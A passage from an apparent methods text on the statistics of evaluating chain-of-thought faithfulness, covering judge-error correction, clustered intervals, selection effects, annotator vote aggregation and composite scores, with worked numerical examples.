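The correction makes the result less precise, because the judge's error rates are estimates. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval for this example runs from about 18% to 37%. An ordinary interval around the uncorrected 40% would be much narrower, about 37% to 43%, and wouldn't contain the corrected rate. Even if the judge read an unlimited number of traces, the interval would only shrink from 9.6 points on either side to about 8.6. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of false alarms, so further human labelling would be more useful on traces that don't disclose the hint. Lee and colleagues provide a procedure for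 dividing the labels between these traces and those that do disclose it.

An imperfect judge also makes models look more alike than they are. With the error rates above, two models with true disclosure rates of 30% and 60% would score 41% and 62%. The judge overstates any true rate below 67% and understates any above it.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines when the correction goes wrong. The denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is Youden's J, a measure of the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. As J gets close to 0, small errors in the estimates cause large changes in the corrected rate. The formula can even return a negative rate. If the judge in the example had reported disclosure in only 15% of traces, which is below its 20% false alarm rate, the corrected rate would be −7%. Rounding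 this up to zero would hide a sign that the estimated error rates may not apply to those traces.

The more tempting mistake is to measure a judge's error rates on one model's traces and reuse them for another model. Suppose the judge in the example has the same sensitivity for a second model but a specificity of only 0.70, perhaps because that model writes longer traces with more stray mentions of professors. The true disclosure rates are 40% for the first model and 35% for the second, but the judge reports 48% and 51%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 40% and 44%, which wrongly suggests that the second model discloses the hint more often.

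Fiedler found such a reversal in real data when comparing two models' accuracy on biology questions. One judge's J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, and the interval for Gemma included zero. The comparison using shared error rates favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its uncertainty, though this removes much of the saving from sharing error rates. Separate estimates are especially important for disclosure rates, because in Young's results the gap between two classifiers was 31 points for one model and 3 points in the opposite direction for another.

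The labelled sample should also resemble the traces the judge will score. GRACE's test set would be poor for estimating error rates on ordinary traces, because Pham and colleagues selected it for cases that are difficult for judges. The formula corrects the judge only towards the human annotators' rule. If they count any mention of a hint as disclosure, the corrected rate estimates how often traces mention hints. If they require the trace to rely on the hint, the error rates and corrected rate will be different for the same judge and traces.

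## Turning individual judgements into rates

A rate can be misleading even when every case behind it is scored correctly. Lu and colleagues' editing experiment, with 150 edited cases made from 70 traces, is a useful example because it has few headline figures and a reader can check most of them by hand.

### Checking a percentage against its denominator

A percentage of a known number of cases can take only certain values. Lu and colleagues report an adoption rate of 71.83% without a denominator. This rate can't be a simple share of 120 cases, because 86 adoptions would be 71.67% and 87 would be 72.50%.

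Among denominators up to 150, only 71 and 142 give 71.83% after rounding (51/71 and 102/142). The annotators may have left 8 of the 150 cases unscored, or the figure may be a weighted average of several rates. Either would be legitimate, so the figure is not fully explained but not necessarily wrong.

The gap still matters to anyone who quotes the figure. A total of 142 would have to include at least 22 of the 30 correct traces, where adopting the edit means accepting a false claim. The adoption rate for real corrections could then be anywhere from 64% to 91%.

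The 22.5% reversal rate is exactly 27 out of 120, and only the 120 hallucinated cases had an error to reverse, so the calculations below use those numbers. Among denominators up to 150, only 60 and 120 produce the unlabelled 48.33%. A denominator of 60 would fit an even split of the 40 hallucinated traces into 20 of each type, with three edits per trace.

The same arithmetic can show that a sample is small. In the control traces, the model accepted 73.68% of its own errors, corrected 15.79% and rejected 10.53%. These percentages match 14, 3 and 2 out of 19 errors, or twice those counts out of 38. At 0.73 errors per trace, 19 errors would come from about 26 traces, and 38 from about 52. The control set contains 2,500 answers, so the annotators probably scored only a small part of it, which is easy to miss when the percentages have two decimal places.

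### Separate rates and the table behind them

If a share $a$ of cases adopted the correction and a share $r$ reversed the hallucination, the share that did both can only be bounded:

$$\max(0,\ a + r - 1)\ \le\ \text{both}\ \le\ \min(a,\ r)$$

The lower bound is above zero only if the two rates add up to more than 100%, because only then must some cases have both outcomes. Here they add up to 94.33%, so the repair rate among adopted corrections could be as low as 0%. The upper bound is 31.3%.

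A single number would settle the matter. With adoptions rounded to 86 out of 120, let $x$ be the number of cases that adopted the correction and reversed the hallucination:

| | Reversed | Not reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopted** | $x$ | $86 - x$ | 86 |
| **Not adopted** | $27 - x$ | $7 + x$ | 34 |
| **Total** | 27 | 93 | 120 |

If $x$ is 27, the top of the range, no answers recovered without adoption. If $x$ is 19, 22% of answers recovered with adoption and 24% without it, so adoption made almost no difference. Both values fit the published rates equally well. An $x$ of 0 is also consistent with those rates, although it would mean that 79% of the cases without adoption recovered.

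The bounds are much tighter when one of the rates is close to 0% or 100%. With 95% adoption and the same reversal rate, between 18% and 24% of adopted corrections would have repaired the answer. But an experimenter can't count on getting such a rate, and each case has five yes-or-no marks, which allow 32 combinations. The simplest solution is to publish the marks, with one row per case. For this experiment, that would be a 150-line file.

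### Three edits of one trace

The usual 95% interval for 27 reversals in 120 cases is

$$0.225 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.225 \times 0.775}{120}}$$

or about 15% to 30%. The formula assumes 120 independent cases, but each hallucinated trace supplied three of them. If the second model doesn't know which document RFC 3866 replaced, all three corrections of that trace will probably fail together.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect. If each trace supplies $m$ cases, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two cases from the same trace, then

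$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad \text{effective sample} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The cases are independent when $\rho = 0$. When $\rho = 1$, the second and third edits add no information, so the experiment effectively has 40 cases.

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 120 | 15% to 30% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 60 | 12% to 33% |
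| 1 | 3 | 40 | 10% to 35% |

The correlation of 0.5 is only an assumption, and correlations measured in other evaluations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a typical value of 0.74 for school mathematics problems made from the same template with different details, but only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same code repository. Three edits of one trace seem closer to the mathematics problems, though that is a guess.

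Ignoring the correlation can make confidence intervals much too narrow. When Qiu took 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. With 10 problems from each of 10 templates, it was 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide and contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu corrects for this by estimating $\rho$ from a pilot or earlier results, then multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the 10-template samples, this raised coverage for single-attempt accuracy to between 93% and 98%. But the correlation depends on the model and the benchmark, so a value borrowed from another study may be very inaccurate.

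If the individual marks are available, nobody needs to assume a correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence from the data. For each trace $c$, subtract the overall average from the score of each of its cases, add up the results and call the total $d_c$. Over $n$ cases,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}$$

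When cases from one trace succeed or fail together, their deviations from the average add up and the squared total is large, but when one succeeds and another fails, the deviations partly cancel. On real evaluations, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the ordinary ones for a reading test with many questions per passage, 1.88 times for a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 1.10 times for another reading test.

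For the editing experiment, the calculation needs only the number of traces with three, two, one and no reversals. Here are three invented ways for 27 reversals to fall on 40 traces:

| Traces with 3 / 2 / 1 / 0 reversals | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 / 0 / 0 / 31 | 10% to 35% |
| 5 / 4 / 4 / 27 | 11% to 34% |
| 0 / 0 / 27 / 13 | 18% to 27% |

The bottom interval is narrower than the ordinary one. This could happen if only the earliest edit ever worked, so that no trace could have more than one reversal. The earliest edit would then succeed 67.5% of the time, and the 22.5% average wouldn't match the success rate of any of the three edits.

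Cases can share more than a trace. All the Type II questions come from the same 50 documents, so two traces may depend on the same obscure fact. Qiu's first analysis had a similar problem. It kept the pilot's templates out of the test set, but most of the original questions behind those templates were in both the pilot and the test set. The safest cluster is therefore the largest unit that cases share, which for the Type II questions may be the document. Miller also suggests reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions. Writing "120 cases from 40 traces", for example, would warn most readers that the cases are not all independent.

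Testing edits on the same traces makes comparisons between them more precise. Suppose the earliest edit repairs 14 of the 40 traces and the latest repairs 6, all of them among the 14. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 20-point difference has an interval of about 1 to 39 points. Subtracting the two results trace by trace, as Miller recommends, narrows the interval to about 7 to 33, because a trace that is hard to repair lowers both rates and its effect cancels out. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for such comparisons, works from a table of individual items instead of two overall scores.

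Generating several continuations of each edited trace also helps, because it averages out the randomness of individual runs, but it doesn't reduce the variation between traces. In Miller's example, a question's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. After a few runs per trace, new traces are a better use of the budget.

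All the intervals so far rely on the normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against using it for samples smaller than a few hundred. In the paper's simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The approximation fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If none of the 30 falsehoods planted in correct traces had reached an answer, the usual formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which the paper recommends along with Bayesian methods, would run from 0% to 11%.

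They also found that Miller's clustered intervals were too narrow in small samples. Of the methods they tried on clustered data, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. For the 22.5% rate, accounting for the dependence between edits matters more than the choice of formula. A rough Wilson interval for an effective sample of 60 is 14% to 35%, close to the 12% to 33% above. Both are much wider than an interval that treats the edits as independent.

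### Averaging over claims or over traces

Suppose one trace has 10 claims, of which 1 is false, and another has 90, of which 30 are false. Pooling the claims gives 31 false out of 100, or 31%. Averaging the two traces' rates, 10% and 33.3%, gives 21.7%. The pooled rate is the chance that a claim drawn at random from all 100 is false, so it helps in estimating the work of checking every claim. The average by trace suits a reader who will see only one trace and wants to know what share of its claims to distrust.

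The two differ whenever a trace's length goes along with its error rate. If $n_i$ is the number of claims in trace $i$, $r_i$ the share that are false and $\bar{n}$ the average length, then

$$\text{pooled rate} - \text{average rate} = \frac{\text{Cov}(n_i,\ r_i)}{\bar{n}}$$

In the example the covariance is 4.67 and the average length is 50, which gives the difference of 9.3 points.

Lu and colleagues count 12.78% of claims in Type I traces as false. This is a pooled rate, because it equals the average number of false claims per trace divided by the average number of claims per trace (6.73/52.66). If longer traces had a higher share of false claims, the average of the rates for each trace would be lower than 12.78%, but the paper doesn't report that average.

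Pooling also makes a sample look larger than it is, because claims from the same trace are clustered, just as edits are. With 53 claims per trace and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the design effect is about 6, so 1,000 claims give about as much information as 160 independent ones.

Lu and colleagues also report a ratio as a percentage increase when they compare hedging words such as "perhaps" and "maybe". They describe "220% more hedging words" in the hallucinated traces, but the averages are 37.14 and 16.92, a ratio of about 2.2, so the increase is 120%. The 219% given for hesitant phrases such as "but wait" is also a ratio and should be 119%. Per claim, the hallucinated traces contain only about 53% more hedging words, because they are longer.

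### Scoring only the traces with right answers

Pooling gives long traces more weight. Some studies also exclude every trace with a wrong answer, often because the effect of an edit is easier to interpret when the answer is right. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* measures how much this exclusion changes the result.

Its main experiment uses arithmetic problems in which each step depends on earlier ones. Every problem appears in three conditions. Take an invented problem that starts from 7, adds 5 and doubles the result:

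- The **factual** condition is the original problem, with the answer 24. It shows whether the model is correct.
- The **causal** condition fixes an intermediate value, for instance by setting the sum to 10. The answer should become 20, and a model that gives 20 counts as compliant.
- The **placebo** condition makes a change that preserves the meaning, so the answer should stay at 24.

The largest run put 1,000 problems to the model GLM-5.3:

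| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complied with the edit** | 299 | 208 | 507 |
| **Did not comply** | 216 | 277 | 493 |
| **Total** | 515 | 485 | 1,000 |

Over all problems, compliance is 507/1,000, or 50.7%. Over the problems that the model first got right, it is 299/515, or 58.1%. The filter therefore raises the score by 7.4 points, with an interval from 4.3 to 10.4. With $A = 1$ for compliance and $C = 1$ for a correct original answer, the gap follows the same rule as the difference between pooled and average rates:

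$$\text{score on correct cases} - \text{score on all cases} = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

The filter is harmless only if compliance and correctness are uncorrelated, or if the model gets everything right, so the filter removes nothing. The gap was also positive for the other three models that made mistakes, at 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, but the intervals for the two smallest gaps include zero.

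Difficulty seems to explain part of the gap. GLM-5.3 complied with 92% of edits when the problem had one editable operation and 32% when it had seven. Its accuracy on the original problems also fell, from 75% to 42%, so keeping only correct cases keeps a larger share of the easy problems than of the hard ones. Variation in the number of operations accounts for 42.8% of the gap, with a wide interval from 27% to 69%, and the rest has no established explanation.

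The gap also depends on how unreadable answers are counted, though the effect on the main result is small. The main analysis counts missing and unparseable responses as non-compliant. GLM-5.3 had 72 of these, 41 of them on problems it initially got wrong, so the rule lowered the score for all cases more than the score for correct ones. Leaving these responses out reduces the gap from 7.36 to 7.14 points. For GLM-5.2, which answered only 100 problems and had the smallest gap, the reduction is about two fifths, from 1.57 to 0.92 points.

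"Compliance" is an odd measure of faithfulness here, because the edit changes the problem, not the model's own reasoning. The model writes a new trace for each condition, so a compliant model has solved an altered problem. A model that can solve a problem is more likely to solve a close variant, which would produce a positive gap whether or not its traces are faithful. The paper also doesn't report placebo results for each model, so some failures to comply may be ordinary arithmetic mistakes. The formula holds for any score and any filter, but the 7.4 points may not apply to edits of a model's own trace.

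Keeping only correct cases could in principle reverse the ranking of two models by compliance. In one simulation, a model with 45% compliance overall rises to 50.4% among correct cases, while a model with 70% overall falls to 30.8%. This reversal depends on faithful reasoning without a shortcut succeeding only once in a thousand attempts. If it succeeds 5% of the time, the share of simulated model pairs with a reversal drops from 41% to under 4%, so such reversals are probably rare.

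The paper recommends scoring every trace where possible and otherwise stating which traces were scored. This selection varies across the 18 earlier papers it reviews. One analysis keeps only correct answers, another keeps only cases where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, and the hint test keeps only answers that switched to the hinted one. The hint test needs its restriction because a trace can disclose the hint's influence only if the hint influenced the answer.

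The RFC experiment also filtered its traces, keeping only the hallucinated ones in which o3 found the same first false sentence every time. Suppose half of all hallucinated traces would pass this filter, and corrections repair 22.5% of those but 12.5% of the rest. The repair rate across all hallucinated traces would then be 17.5%, so the filter would have raised the measured repair rate by 5 percentage points.

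### When majorities contradict each other

Annotators' votes can combine into an impossible result even if each annotator is consistent. Suppose three people judge whether a model adopted a correction, whether the trace supports the answer, and whether both are true:

| | Adopted | Trace supports answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
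| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Two out of three accept each part, but two out of three reject the combination. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, or the doctrinal paradox when it arises among judges on a court.

Any voting rule that removes the problem must give up one of three modest conditions. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proved that no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group verdicts if it accepts any combination of individually consistent opinions, treats all annotators alike, and decides each statement only from the votes on that statement, by the same rule each time.

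The most practical approach is to vote only on the parts and compute the combination with a program. In the example, this gives "yes" to both parts. A second approach is to vote only on the combination, which gives "no" and leaves the parts undecided. A third is to let one senior annotator settle the whole case, which guarantees consistency but gives that person more say than the others.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) instead restricts the pattern of opinions. Majority judgements are consistent if the annotators can be lined up so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. This happens when annotators differ only in strictness, since a lenient annotator then accepts everything that a stricter one accepts. The three annotators in the table don't fit this pattern,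 because the last two are strict about different things. A researcher can check the marks for the pattern but can't impose it.

Taking a majority vote on each part of a compound judgement can give a noticeably different rate from taking it on the combination. Suppose three annotators judge whether corrections were "adopted and consistent", and each annotator accepts each part 80% of the time, independently of the other part and of the other annotators. A majority accepts a given part in 89.6% of cases, so majorities accept both parts in 80%. Each annotator accepts the combination only 64% of the time, so a majority accepts it in 70% of cases. Real annotators agree more often than this, which makes the difference smaller. Scoring the parts and computing the combination from them seems the better default, because other researchers can then see exactly how each compound mark arose.

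### One score or several

There are good reasons to combine a model's half a dozen rates into a single score. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to rank them, and a training method usually needs a single quantity to improve. Fixing the formula for the score in advance also makes it harder to report only the rate that turned out well.

But the formula can decide the winner. In this invented comparison, both models receive the same corrections:

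| | Adopted | Trace supports answer | Answer repaired | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 15% | 65% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model A has the higher arithmetic mean because its two high rates offset its low one. Model B has the higher geometric mean, which drops sharply when any one rate is low. The choice depends on the user's goal. Most users who want correct answers would choose B, but someone studying how models take up inserted text might reasonably prefer A.

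Some of the six outcomes also don't belong in an average. Adoption is good only after a correction, and persistence is in the opposite direction from the rest. Trace change is close to 100% for nearly every model, so including it mostly raises all the scores by a similar amount.

Composite scores have less reliable error bars too. Bowyer and colleagues examined F1, the harmonic mean of two rates. The usual formula for an interval doesn't apply to F1 because it isn't a simple average over cases. Resampling the data gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Simulating from a Bayesian model of the underlying counts worked well, but readers can't do this when a paper publishes only the composite score.

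A better composite is defined case by case. A researcher could call a correction successful only if the model adopted it, the trace supports the new answer and the answer is right, then report the share of successes. This share is easy to interpret, needs no weights, and is a proportion with an ordinary clustered interval. It can't be calculated from the separate rates, which would allow a success rate anywhere from 0 to 15% for model A and from 0 to 60% for model B.

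The strict definition also has drawbacks. It counts it as a failure when a model ignores a clumsy correction but finds the right answer by another route. It also leaves few successes to analyse. The RFC experiment had 27 reversals, so at most 27 of its 120 corrections could qualify, an average of nine for each of the three insertion points. With so few successes, only a very large difference between the insertion points could be distinguished from chance.
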